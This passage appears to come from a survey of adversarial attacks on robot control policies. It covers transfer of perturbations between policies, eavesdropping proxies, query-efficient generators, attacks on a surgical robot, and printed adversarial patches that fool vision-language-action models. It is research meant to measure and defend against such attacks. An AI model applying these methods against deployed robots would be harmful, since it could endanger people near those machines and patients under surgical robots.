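AAT takes far longer to prepare. A fifth of its training data consisted of episodes under FGSM. FGSM takes 7.8 ms per perturbation on Walker, so computing the perturbations for 8,000 such episodes of 1,000 steps would take over 17 hours. AAT saves 5.2 ms per step compared with FGSM, so it would have to attack 12 million steps to make up the time spent on this part of its preparation. An attacker would need another reason to train it, such as a greater loss of return or a per-step time limit that FGSM can't meet.

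The attacks that need the least computation to run often need a lot to prepare because they search in advance. PGD runs a new search at every step and doesn't reuse the result. Differential evolution searches once, using millions of simulated steps, and produces eight constants for Ant, which take eight multiplications per step to apply. A learned adversary stores the result of its search in a network's weights, so it still needs a forward pass at each step, but it can respond to the robot's posture.

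OSFW(U) is an exception that takes little computation both to prepare and to run, because it doesn't search. It averages gradients from one backward pass per recorded state and never checks the result against the return. However, it needs access to the critic's weights and, on these two robots, a large budget.

All these break-even points assume that the victim policy stays the same. If its owner retrains it, FGSM needs only the new weights, while attacks prepared in advance may require repeating a 21-hour search or a 40-million-step training run. This preparation would be easier to justify if a perturbation prepared against one policy also harmed its successor or other policies trained for the same task.

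## Whether a perturbation made for one policy harms another

Transfer is the harm that a perturbation made against one policy does to another. It determines whether an attacker without the victim policy's weights can use a surrogate to craft the attack, and whether a prepared attack still works after the owner retrains the victim.

### Three meanings of transfer, and how to measure it

The literature uses "transfer" for three procedures. In the most common one, the attacker computes a new perturbation at every state the victim visits, using gradients from a surrogate policy instead of the victim's. In the second, the attacker computes one fixed perturbation and reuses it at later steps or in later episodes, as Tekgul and Marchal did with universal perturbations. The victim usually stays the same, so this tests whether a perturbation carries over to new states, not to new policies. In the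 third, the attacker trains an adversary network against one policy and then runs it against another.

To measure transfer between policies, one can compare the return that the victim loses under the transferred attack with the return it loses under the same attack computed directly against it. All the returns must come from the same victim at the same budget:

$$T_{\text{raw}}=\frac{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{transferred}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{direct}}}.$$

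This ratio overstates transfer if the victim is sensitive to any disturbance at all. Replacing the clean return with the return under random noise of the same size corrects for this:

$$T=\frac{R_{\text{noise}}-R_{\text{transferred}}}{R_{\text{noise}}-R_{\text{direct}}}.$$

Suppose a policy's return is 5,000 undisturbed, 4,700 under noise, 3,500 under a transferred attack and 2,000 under a direct one. Relative to the undisturbed return, the transferred attack causes a drop of 1,500 and the direct attack a drop of 3,000, so the raw ratio is 0.50. Relative to the return under noise, the drops are 1,200 and 2,700, so the corrected ratio is 0.44.

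The correction is small here but can change the conclusion. In the experiments by Nakanishi and colleagues, uniform noise cut the return of a SAC policy on Ant from 6,583 to 996, and MAD cut it to −27. A surrogate attack on that policy that did no better than noise would have a raw ratio of 0.85 but a corrected ratio of zero.

A negative corrected ratio means the transferred attack did less harm than noise. A ratio above 1 is possible because a direct attack isn't necessarily the most harmful one possible. Both ratios depend on the budget. Once the budget is large enough for both the direct and transferred attacks to topple the robot immediately, the ratio approaches 1 even if the surrogate is a poor match.

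### Surrogates trained on the same task

Huang and colleagues first tested transfer between trained policies, in Atari games with discrete actions. They computed FGSM perturbations on one policy and applied them to another. The two policies differed in their random starting weights and training experience, and in some tests also in their training algorithm. Attacks were strongest when computed with the victim's own weights, weaker when transferred between policies trained with the same algorithm, and weakest when transferred across algorithms. Even attacks transferred across algorithms lowered scores considerably in most games. They lost the least strength when the budget limited the sum of all changes, so that the attacker altered a few pixels strongly.

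Results from Pan and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer almost perfectly between continuous-control policies. They attacked DDPG policies with FGSM, once using the victim's gradients and once using a surrogate's. The attacker trains the surrogate in the same environment and with the same algorithm as the victim, following a design by Huang and colleagues. Pan and colleagues measured returns over the first 500 steps.

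| Robot and $\epsilon$ | Unattacked | FGSM through the victim | FGSM through the surrogate | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 1.27 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 0.99 |
| Hopper, 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 0.98 |
| Hopper, 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 0.99 |

On HalfCheetah at the smaller budget, the surrogate's gradient harmed the victim more than the victim's own gradient did, and far more than the finite differences that Pan and colleagues computed by querying the victim. One-step attacks extrapolate from the slope at the clean observation, so another network's gradient can happen to point in a more harmful direction.

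The Hopper figures are weaker evidence than they look. Every attack Pan and colleagues tried on Hopper, at both budgets, left a return between 1,687 and 1,844. Both versions of FGSM had probably reached a floor, so the ratio would be close to 1 whichever surrogate was used. The results for the two robots also lack a noise baseline, so the corrected ratio is unknown.

He and colleagues found much poorer transfer. Their victims were policies for the DeepMind Control Suite that took camera images as input. Both victims and surrogates were trained with D4PG, a distributed successor of DDPG, and A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that trains several copies of the agent in parallel. FGSM was fairly strong in every task when it used the victim's gradients, but it lost much of its effect when it used a surrogate's, above all on Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker. He and colleagues attribute this to overfitting,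 meaning that the perturbations exploited peculiarities of the surrogate that the victim didn't share.

They show the control results mainly as charts, but give exact scores for six Atari games. The raw ratios below are calculated from those scores for PPO victims in two of the games, Breakout and Pong. EDGE picks critical time steps and perturbs them with the slow Carlini–Wagner attack. PA-AD and AAT are trained attackers, so their rows illustrate the third meaning of transfer.

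| Attack | Breakout, direct | Breakout, transferred | Ratio | Pong, direct | Pong, transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 426.6 | 426.6 | | 21.0 | 21.0 | |
| FGSM | 40.6 | 130.3 | 0.77 | −19.6 | 20.3 | 0.02 |
| EDGE | 50.3 | 60.8 | 0.97 | −15.1 | −6.0 | 0.75 |
| PA-AD | 65.7 | 99.9 | 0.91 | −10.1 | −15.7 | 1.18 |
| AAT | 6.9 | 20.2 | 0.97 | −19.9 | −19.0 | 0.98 |

In He and colleagues' Pong experiment, FGSM made the victim lose almost every point when computed on the victim's own policy, but had no visible effect when computed on a surrogate. Pan and colleagues found no such drop in strength in the same game, where the direct and surrogate attacks both lowered the score from 6 to −14. One difference is that He and colleagues trained their surrogate with A2C, a relative of A3C, while their victims were trained with other algorithms and had a different network architecture.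 The weaker transfer in their experiment fits Huang and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer less well across algorithms, although He and Pan's groups also measured their perturbation budgets differently.

The trained attackers kept nearly all of their effect in both games, and they transferred between the control policies with some loss. On Walker, a D4PG victim's return was 61 when AAT had learned from attacks on the victim itself and 128 when it had learned from a substitute. On Humanoid, the returns were 6 and 28. A transfer ratio compares how much return each attack removes, so it can be close to 1 despite these differences. If the Walker policy earned 800 undisturbed (an assumed figure), the raw ratio would be 0.91.

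### Proxies built by eavesdropping

Training a surrogate by reinforcement learning requires access to the environment, which an outsider may not have. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020) studied an attacker that can alter the victim's observations but never acts in the game, and learns only from recordings of the signals that pass between the victim and its environment. They trained a different proxy network for each set of signals and attacked DQN and PPO policies in four Atari games.

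| Signals overheard | What the proxy learns to predict | Strength of the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | The victim's next action | About equal to a surrogate trained in the game |
| Observations and rewards | The discounted reward still to come | Generally needs a larger budget |
| Observations only | The next image | Generally weaker, but about equal to the surrogate in Breakout |

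Small random noise alone damaged ordinary Atari policies, so Inkawhich and colleagues first trained the victim policies to tolerate it. This training removed much of the noise effect that the corrected ratio corrects for mathematically, so the remaining harm came mostly from the direction of the perturbation.

The image-predicting proxy's output is quite unlike a policy's, but attacks using its gradients still worked on the victims. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute its success in Breakout to the game's predictability. The next image depends only on the current one and the victim's action, so a network that predicts the next image has implicitly learned the policy.

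As in continuous control, a gradient attack on the proxy that predicts rewards needs a target that differs from the network's current output. Inkawhich and colleagues used the output plus a small constant. If the constant is positive, moving away from that target lowers the predicted value, which makes the attack a form of min-V.

For torques, Inkawhich and colleagues note, the action-predicting proxy would simply become a regression model. They didn't test one.

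### An attack learned from demonstrations

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, applied a related idea to continuous control. They attacked safe controllers, which are trained to do a task while keeping a separate safety cost low. This cost is the number of steps on which the robot breaks a rule, such as by leaving a corridor or driving too fast. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching simulator, but never queries the victim controller or sees the rule.

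The preparation produces three networks:

1. A dynamics model $f(o,a)$ learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the present observation and action.
2. A scoring network $\hat c$ learns to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations that the attacker's own policy produces in the simulator.
3. The attacker's policy, $\pi_s$, trains to earn task reward while avoiding observations with high scores. After two rounds of improving the score and the policy in turn, it becomes the surrogate.

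At each control step, the attacker uses 25 steps of PGD to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat c\big(f(o,\ \pi_s(o+\delta))\big).$$

The dynamics model receives the clean observation $o$, just as the critic receives the true state in the corrected min-Q attack. The perturbation can therefore raise the score only by changing the surrogate's action. The score measures how much a situation differs from the recorded behaviour, not necessarily how dangerous it is.

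Fan and colleagues tested their attack on five tasks at three budgets each. It raised the safety cost more than random noise did in 12 of the 15 cases, and in seven of those it also beat two attacks that used the victim's own critics. On CarRun, where a simulated car must stay within a corridor, the attack at its largest budget raised average violations per 300-step episode from 0.1 to 257. Such harm does not always show up in return. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the victim's return hardly changed while its violations rose from almost none to about 12 per episode.

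The paper also reports attacks that run the same objective through the victim's actor, so a corrected transfer ratio can be calculated from rises in cost instead of falls in return. The table gives this ratio for $\epsilon=0.10$. Without an attack, the average cost was below 1 in every task.

| Task | Cost under noise | Cost through the surrogate | Cost through the victim | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
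|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 | 0.25 | −0.46 |

The ratios are approximate, because the noise and victim columns are averages over 20 episodes and the surrogate column is an average over 50. But they vary far too much for a single figure to describe how well surrogate attacks transfer. On CarCircle, the surrogate attack did almost as much harm as the attack that used the victim's gradients. On DroneRun, it did about half as much harm as noise, so an attacker without the victim's gradients would have done more harm with noise. A perturbation that pushes steadily in a harmless direction can do less damage than one that keeps changing direction.

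Fan and colleagues then drove a small wheeled robot around an indoor track at $\epsilon=0.1$. They measured cost as the percentage of steps in a 300-step segment that the robot either spent breaking a limit or lost by leaving the track. An attack that maximised the change in action, a form of MAD, caused a cost of 83.9% with the victim's gradients and 34.7% with the surrogate's. The cost under noise was 8.0%, about the same as with no attack, so the corrected ratio is 0.35. With the demonstration-guided objective, the cost fell only from 81.9% to 65.2%, a corrected ratio of 0.77. This second drop could be due to chance, because each attack with the victim's gradients covered only five segments.

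Both comparisons used the same surrogate and robot, so the difference comes from the objective. Maximising the change in action exploits the surrogate's particular sensitivities. The other objective is to find an action that leads somewhere the recordings don't cover. Where an action leads depends on the robot and the track, which are the same for the victim.

The recordings can come from a policy other than the victim. Fan and colleagues repeated the simulated attacks with recordings from a different policy for the same task. Over 33 combinations of policies and budgets, the median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. However, the attack was less reliable on these newly trained victims than in the main result. It beat noise in 25 of 33 cases with another policy's recordings and in only 19 with the victim's own.

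### Physical states from which several policies fall

Xiong and colleagues measured transfer for a search-based attack instead of a gradient-based one. Their attack changed the robot's physical state and left the policy's observations accurate. They recorded a run, shifted the state slightly at each point along it, and let the policy continue from there. They used Bayesian optimisation to search for shifts that made the robot fall or otherwise break a safety condition. They then started other policies, trained for the same robot by other algorithms, from the harmful states.

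On Hopper, the share of harmful states that also defeated a second policy depended strongly on the direction of transfer:

| Harmful states found for | Share that defeated A2C | Share that defeated PPO |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 100% | 13% |
| PPO | 98% | 100% |
| TRPO | 97% | 23% |

States that made PPO fail nearly always made A2C fail too, but the reverse rarely happened. Transfer therefore depends on how robust the receiving policy is, not only on how similar the two policies are, because similarity would be the same in both directions.

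Transfer also varied between robots. More than 78% of the states found for a DDPG policy on Ant defeated each of the other four Ant policies. Harmful states transferred less often on HalfCheetah, and those found for its SAC policy rarely harmed any other policy.

The experiment did not measure how often A2C falls when started from PPO's unperturbed states, and this control could change how the results are interpreted. On Hopper, the search could move each coordinate by at most 0.001, so the states it found for PPO are almost the same as those in PPO's ordinary gait. A2C therefore started mid-stride, at a speed and posture it may never have encountered, and might have fallen even without the perturbation. Random shifts around A2C's own path made it fall only 1.3% of the time, but this does not rule out that explanation, because those states were close to A2C's own gait.

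### Shared weak states, shared directions and overfitting

Most of these states were recoverable, and the ordinary policies failed there because they had not learned how to recover. Xiong and colleagues trained a second policy to take over whenever a classifier detected danger, and it prevented 97.8% of the failures for PPO on Hopper and 94.3% of those for DDPG on Ant. They also suggest that some states might defeat every policy because no action could save the robot, but the success of their defence limits how many failures this can explain.

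If two policies are vulnerable at the same moment, such as when landing, nearly any disturbance at that moment will harm both. Noise and transferred attacks then both become stronger, which raises the raw transfer ratio but not necessarily the corrected one. The corrected ratio is high only if the two policies are also sensitive to changes in the same direction.

The evidence for shared directions is good in some tasks. Fan and colleagues attacked CarCircle controllers trained under noise or other perturbations. Noise raised their cost to at most 15, but the surrogate attack raised it to between 65 and 72. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that an attack transfers if the proxy's loss has a similar input gradient to the victim's, even if their outputs differ completely. They support this with images showing which pixels each network responds to, rather than by measuring how well the gradients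 agree.

The linear policy used earlier shows how much agreement an attacker needs. Let the surrogate and victim each have one torque and weights of equal magnitude $w$, and let the signs of their weights agree on a fraction $p$ of the $d$ inputs. The surrogate's sign attack pushes the victim's torque the intended way on $pd$ inputs and the opposite way on the rest, so

$$\Delta a=\epsilon\,d\,w\,(2p-1).$$

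The transferred shift is $2p-1$ times the direct one, where $p$ is the fraction of signs that agree. Half of the effect remains if three quarters of the signs agree, and none remains if only half agree, as they would by chance.

When there are many inputs, a transferred perturbation can shift the torque more than noise does, even with slight agreement. Its shift is $(2p-1)\sqrt{3d}$ times the typical shift from uniform noise. With 60% agreement, this is 1.4 times on HalfCheetah and 3.6 times on Ant. The loss of return need not scale by the same factor, because a robot may tolerate the change in torque or fall.

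Policies that control the same robot may respond similarly to a perturbation, because their inputs represent the same quantities and any policy that keeps the body upright must correct a forward tilt somehow. Differences in gait and training algorithm make their responses less similar, which would explain why perturbations transfer less well across algorithms.

With **overfitting**, by contrast, more optimisation against the surrogate should, beyond some point, harm the surrogate more and the victim less. Inkawhich and colleagues saw something like this. Their iterated attack with momentum did no better on the victims than a single step, and they suggest that it adapted too closely to the surrogate. The Pong results from He and colleagues point the other way. EDGE, which optimises for much longer than FGSM, had a transfer ratio of 0.75, compared with 0.02 for FGSM. But EDGE also produced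 larger perturbations by mean squared error, which may have compensated for a poor match. A direct test would hold the perturbation size and the two policies fixed and vary only the number of steps.

Using a surrogate also doesn't always cause overfitting, because Pan and colleagues' one-step attack lost no strength on HalfCheetah. Training AAT on data from two or three surrogates instead of one made little difference to He and colleagues' results in Pong and Qbert, another Atari game, although the more varied data should have reduced overfitting.

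### Fixed rules, searches and the comparison that would settle it

Fixed rules, such as adding random noise or pushing each reading against its sign, are applied the same way to every policy, so there is no policy-specific perturbation to transfer. They need no surrogate and can't overfit one. Their effect still varies between victims, as noise did with PPO and SAC on Ant, but not knowing the victim doesn't weaken the attack.

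A trial-and-error search, by contrast, adapts the perturbation to the policy it queries. Otomo and colleagues' search on Ant, for example, concentrated the perturbation on the leg that drove the policy forward. Ant's four legs are built alike, so a second policy might rely on a different one, and the same perturbation would then be concentrated on the wrong leg. Part of the harm measured during a search is also due to luck and won't recur when the perturbation is tested again, even on the same policy.

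The linear model gives no reason to expect search attacks to transfer better or worse than gradient attacks. Suppose an attacker draws 200 random perturbations and keeps the one that shifts the surrogate's torque furthest. On average, it shifts the victim's torque by $2p-1$ times as much, the same factor as for the sign attack. Any difference in transfer must come from something the linear model omits, such as nonlinearity in the networks, the objective, or chance in measured returns.

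In the same model, with 17 inputs, the best of 200 draws tested on the victim achieves 38% of the sign attack's shift. A surrogate gradient does as well when 69% of the signs agree, and better when more do. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' HalfCheetah result at the smaller budget, where the surrogate's gradient did more harm than queries to the victim, though they used the queries to estimate a gradient instead of testing draws.

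The experiments described here do not establish whether gradient attacks or searches transfer better, because none of them makes a matched comparison. Such a comparison would attack one surrogate with both methods, using the same budget and objective. It would then apply both perturbations to the same victims, with noise as the baseline and a direct attack of each kind as the reference. Fan and colleagues come closest, because they compared surrogate gradients with random rules at equal budgets and access. But nobody prepared those rules against any policy, so the comparison shows only how often a surrogate is worth building. Xiong and colleagues transferred the results of a search, but they moved the robot instead of altering its readings and did not test a gradient attack alongside it.

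## Policies that see through cameras

Many robots take camera images as input instead of a list of joint angles and velocities. An 84-by-84 colour image, a common input in reinforcement learning, contains 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers, about 1,200 times as many as a HalfCheetah observation. An attacker typically changes each number by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

The linear policy with equal weights shows how this affects each method. In the table, a "probe pair" is simultaneous perturbation along one random direction, which takes two queries.

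| Inputs | Queries for two-sided differences | Sign attack compared with typical uniform noise | Shift from one probe pair, as a share of the sign attack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (HalfCheetah) | 34 | 7 times | 20% |
| 111 (Ant) | 222 | 18 times | 8% |
| 21,168 (image) | 42,336 | 252 times | 0.5% |

Backpropagation still needs only one backward pass, so an attacker who has the policy's weights gains more from each step. As before, the advantage shrinks when some numbers matter more than others. If only a tenth of them mattered, the ratio would be about 80 instead of 252.

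An attacker without the policy's weights would need too many queries to test every input coordinate at every time step. The attacker can instead use a surrogate's gradients or use a limited number of queries more efficiently, for example by training a network to produce the perturbations.

### SEBA: training a generator on few queries

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, trained such a network to attack image-based policies with continuous actions. The attacker sees the victim's actions and the rewards but not its weights. SEBA has four parts:

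1. A world model learns from real steps to predict the next image and reward.
2. A shadow critic, $Q_{\text{shadow}}$, learns to estimate the return from a perturbed image and the action the victim takes in response.
3. A generator $G$ turns a clean image into a perturbation of at most 8/255 per number.
4. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell clean images from perturbed ones.

Training alternates between two stages. In one, the generator stays fixed while the critic learns from episodes under attack. In the other, the critic stays fixed while the generator lowers the loss

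$$L_G=-\log D(s')+\lambda\,Q_{\text{shadow}}(s',a),\qquad s'=s+G(s),\quad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

The first term rewards perturbations that look natural, and the second rewards those that lead to a low return. SEBA counts here as a learned adversary because its critic estimates the return under continued attack.

The victim is a black box, so the gradient cannot pass through the action $a$. The gradient reaches the generator only through the critic's image input, the same route that made min-V unreliable. Training the critic on perturbed images appears to compensate, since the critic can learn which perturbations preceded low returns. When Huang, Jin and colleagues trained the critic on clean images instead, the attack weakened, and the victim's return on Walker Walk rose from 36 to 118.

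SEBA's training used 160,000 real steps and 800,000 queries to the victim, because the world model simulated four more steps for every real one and the victim had to choose an action in all five. Without the world model, the attack was about as strong but needed 800,000 real steps. Once trained, the generator needs no queries, whereas two-sided differences would use 800,000 in 19 time steps.

The attacks targeted SAC policies trained on images. The table gives average returns over ten random seeds. SimBA and Square are heuristic searches. SimBA tries random directions one at a time, and Square tries random square blocks of pixels.

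| Task | Unattacked | PGD | MAD | SimBA | Square | SA-RL | PA-AD | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 29 | 52 | 183 | 272 | 147 | 2 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 150 | 69 | 752 | 631 | 324 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 39 | 33 | 258 | 326 | 186 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 26 | 3 | 871 | 593 | 45 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 1.3 | 5 | 652 | 332 | 25 | 1.3 |

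SEBA left the lowest return on every task except Hopper Stand, where it tied with MAD for the lowest. More surprisingly, SimBA did more harm than PGD on four tasks and more than MAD on three, without using any gradients. It needed 400 queries at every time step, so it would exceed SEBA's whole query budget after 2,000 steps. Estimating a gradient exactly takes too many queries in high dimensions, but a search can evidently find a harmful perturbation without such an estimate.

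The main comparison has no random-noise control, so it doesn't show how much of the damage any perturbation of this size would cause. Square is a partial substitute for that control. It had no effect on Reacher Hard and a modest effect on Walker Walk, so these policies tolerate some changes of the full permitted size.

SA-RL and PA-AD did worse than SEBA, even though each trained for 4 million steps. Huang, Jin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploring perturbations with 21,168 dimensions. That explanation fits SA-RL better than PA-AD, because PA-AD's director was originally designed to choose only a target action. However, they gave PA-AD SEBA's generator architecture to run it on images, which may have removed this advantage. PA-AD did more harm than SEBA in all three Atari games tested, where the actions are discrete.

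### Manipulation policies learn by imitation

Most recent work on camera-based attacks concerns robot arms. Most of the policies that control these arms learn by imitating human operators, not by reinforcement learning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. A world action model (WAM) also learns to predict how the scene will change.

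Imitation learning needs no reward, so researchers report the share of trials in which the robot completes its task rather than the return. There is also no critic to attack, so attackers mostly follow MAD's approach and try to change the action or the network's internal features as much as possible.

BadWAM, the query-only attack mentioned earlier, targets three WAMs built on the same pretrained video model. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, each input contains 301,056 numbers. Each time the robot plans its next movements, the attacker makes one query to record the clean actions, then runs eight probe pairs. The attacker uses each pair to move the perturbation one step towards a larger change in the actions. The perturbation budget is 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 8/255 of the brightness range.

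Li and colleagues ran 20 trials per task. They also tested uniform noise at the same budget and a gradient-based white-box attack. The table gives success rates for two of the models. The joint model predicts images and actions together, while the other predicts images first and derives actions from them.

| Model | Unattacked | Uniform noise | BadWAM | White-box gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
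| Images first | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

The success rate of the third model, which outputs actions without predicting images, fell from 96.5% to 43.1% under BadWAM. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, BadWAM lowered success by only 7 to 18 percentage points.

In the table, noise alone caused nearly three quarters as much loss as BadWAM. Similarly, for the linear policy with this many inputs, eight probe pairs would shift an action two to three times as far as typical noise, but less than 1% as far as a full sign attack. The white-box figures probably understate how strong gradient attacks can be, because that attack computed one perturbation at the start of each episode and reused it.

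Perturbing more queries strengthened the attack only slightly. Li and colleagues varied the number of perturbed queries in a version of the attack that also tries to leave the predicted images unchanged. Going from 1 query to 32 lowered the joint model's success from 67.8% to 60.3%, while the time per decision rose from 2.6 to 28.7 seconds. Those times include heavy logging, but the attack would still delay a real robot. The size of the perturbation mattered much more, with success falling from 97.3% at a budget of 0.01 to zero at 0.20.

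Li and colleagues also computed perturbations on one model and applied them to another. The transferred attacks left success rates only 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than direct attacks did. With success rates in place of returns, the raw transfer ratios are 0.85 to 0.93. Correcting for noise lowers them to 0.48 to 0.73, even though the models share a pretrained backbone.

### Three attacks on a surgical robot

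In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three policies controlling a physical surgical robot. The robot worked on artificial tissue, either removing fragments (debridement) or inserting a needle (suturing). The policies were ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions; Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise into a movement over several passes; and π0, a VLA. All three had learned from 80 to 100 demonstrations per task.

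The attacks differ in the information they use, but all of them need the policy's weights:

- The universal perturbation (UAP) uses the training images to compute one fixed pattern in advance.
- PGD computes a new perturbation for every live image.
- The temporal photometric attack (TPA) trains a generator on the training images, then runs it once on each live image.

The table gives successes out of ten trials when each attack tried to change the action as much as possible, along with the computing time per image.

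| Policy and task | Unattacked | Random noise | UAP | PGD | TPA | PGD time | TPA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, debridement | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 84 ms | 3.9 ms |
| Diffusion Policy, debridement | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4,642 ms | 7.4 ms |
| π0, debridement | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,050 ms | 7.8 ms |
| ACT, suturing | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 103 ms | 4.2 ms |
| Diffusion Policy, suturing | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4,841 ms | 17.8 ms |
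| π0, suturing | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3,201 ms | 7.7 ms |

Random noise prevented at most one success in ten, so the direction of the perturbation clearly mattered here. But with so few trials, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

PGD and TPA scored the same, but TPA, unlike PGD, has no hard limit on how much it can change an image. Its training only encourages changes that resemble ordinary shifts in brightness or contrast. In debridement, its images scored between 0.68 and 0.81 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.97 for PGD.

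PGD is also easier to notice because it takes long enough to visibly slow the video. Nine students watched recordings of the attacks and pressed a key when something looked wrong. On average, they reacted after 1.8 seconds under PGD, 5.2 seconds under TPA and 6.3 seconds under UAP.

Jin and colleagues applied attacks prepared on ACT to π0 in the suturing task. UAP transferred poorly. TPA still disrupted π0, but a generator trained on debridement had a limited effect on suturing. They suggest that the generator depends on the images and actions of its training task, which policies for the same task share.

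### One printed pattern for several models

An adversarial patch replaces a small region of the image, so its budget is the area of that region instead of a limit on the change to each pixel value. The attacker optimises one pattern in advance and leaves it in view. A patch also hides part of the scene, so experiments need a random patch of the same size and position as a control.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, used OpenVLA-7B, a public vision-language-action model, to optimise a patch covering 5% of the image. The optimisation pushes the model's visual features away from their values on the clean image, draws its attention to the patch and weakens the match between image and instruction. To keep the patch from depending on quirks of one model, a second optimisation repeatedly adds small changes to the image that counteract the patch.

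Lu, Yu and colleagues made one patch from simulated images and another from real ones, and tested both in LIBERO with 100 trials for each of its four groups of tasks. They attacked two kinds of policy fine-tuned from OpenVLA, as well as π0, which has a different architecture and training history.

| Victim | Unattacked | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
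| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patches sharply reduced success on a model closely related to the surrogate but had little effect on π0. Random patches were tested as a control only on the surrogate, where they lowered success from 76.5% to 71.7%. Most of the 6-point loss that the simulated patch caused on π0 could therefore come from hiding part of the scene.

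The attack depended mostly on the feature objective. Removing it raised the second victim's task success from 61.5% to 85.75%, while removing any other main component changed the result by at most 2 points. Lu, Yu and colleagues also found that a linear map from the surrogate's features explained about 65% of the variation in a victim's features, so a patch that shifts the surrogate's features will tend to shift the victim's too.

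A year later, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) obtained much stronger transfer to unrelated models in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They optimised a patch on FastWAM, a world action model, to change the last internal layer before the action. The simulator renders the patch with correct perspective and occlusion, as a 25-centimetre square under an object the robot must handle. They tested it unchanged on four other policies, with 400 trials per entry. The last column shows the lowest success rate at three other places on the tabletop.

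| Policy | Unattacked | Random patch under object | Optimised patch under object | Optimised patch elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 76.0% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 80.25% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.25% | 76.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 75.25% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 50.0% |

The patch removed 27 to 52 more points than a random patch in the same place. Nobody optimised a patch directly on the four victims, so a transfer ratio isn't available.

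The patch's placement mattered as much as its pattern. On LaWAM, a random patch under the object lowered performance by 7 points and the optimised patch elsewhere lowered it by 19, but the optimised patch under the object lowered it by 57. The attack combines a gradient-based pattern with a simple placement rule.

The same rule lets the attacker choose which part of a task fails. In six tasks with two objects, Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the unchanged patch under the second object. The robot completed only 10 of 300 trials, but in 87% of the failures it had already handled the first object correctly.

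### Attacks through a shared vision network

Some patches depend almost entirely on the victim's vision network. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) optimised a patch using only six images from one task and the public image encoder that several world action models reuse. The patch covered 6.5% of the input and reduced FastWAM's success rate on LIBERO from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch left it at 81.45%. The same optimised patch left two versions of another model, DreamWAM, with success rates of 1.45% and 1.00%.

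The attack depended on that encoder and on the patch's exact position in the image. In another corner, the patch did about as little harm as a random one. Liu, Lin and colleagues adapted the method to patches that lie under objects. On FastWAM, their version lowered task success by 21 points more than a random patch did. The difference was less than 3 points on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which use other vision networks.

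Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, optimised patches on the public vision-language models from which developers had built the robot policies. The patches worked best against policies built from the model used to optimise them. They had almost no effect where fine-tuning had substantially changed the inherited features, or where the policy refined its actions over several passes. A plain grey patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68.75% to 48.15%, so comparing the optimised patches only with the unattacked rate would greatly exaggerate the effect of optimisation.

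### What carries back to joint angles and velocities

The patch results are the least likely to carry over to policies that read joint angles, because a list of joint readings has no region to cover and no object to put a pattern under. The closest equivalent is a large change to a few sensors. These policies also usually start from random weights, so an attacker can't download the pretrained network that the victim's features came from. BadWAM and the attacks on the surgical robot altered only the images, so they don't test attacks on joint readings.

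The effects of dimension don't carry back either. SA-RL's poor results on images, for example, are no reason to doubt it on joint readings.

SEBA's approach to training a critic is more likely to carry over to policies that read states such as joint angles, because it doesn't depend on pixels. The learned $Q_{adv}$ attack on actions already showed the value of a critic that accounts for further attacks. PGD's running time should also still depend on the policy's design, because a diffusion policy that reads joint angles still needs several passes to produce an action, and an attacker must differentiate through them.

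The object-linked patch suggests that transfer doesn't require a shared vision network. The policies it attacked had different architectures but performed the same tasks with the same simulated robot. Policies that read joint angles can also share tasks and a robot, and the demonstration-guided attack on safe controllers already relied on this.
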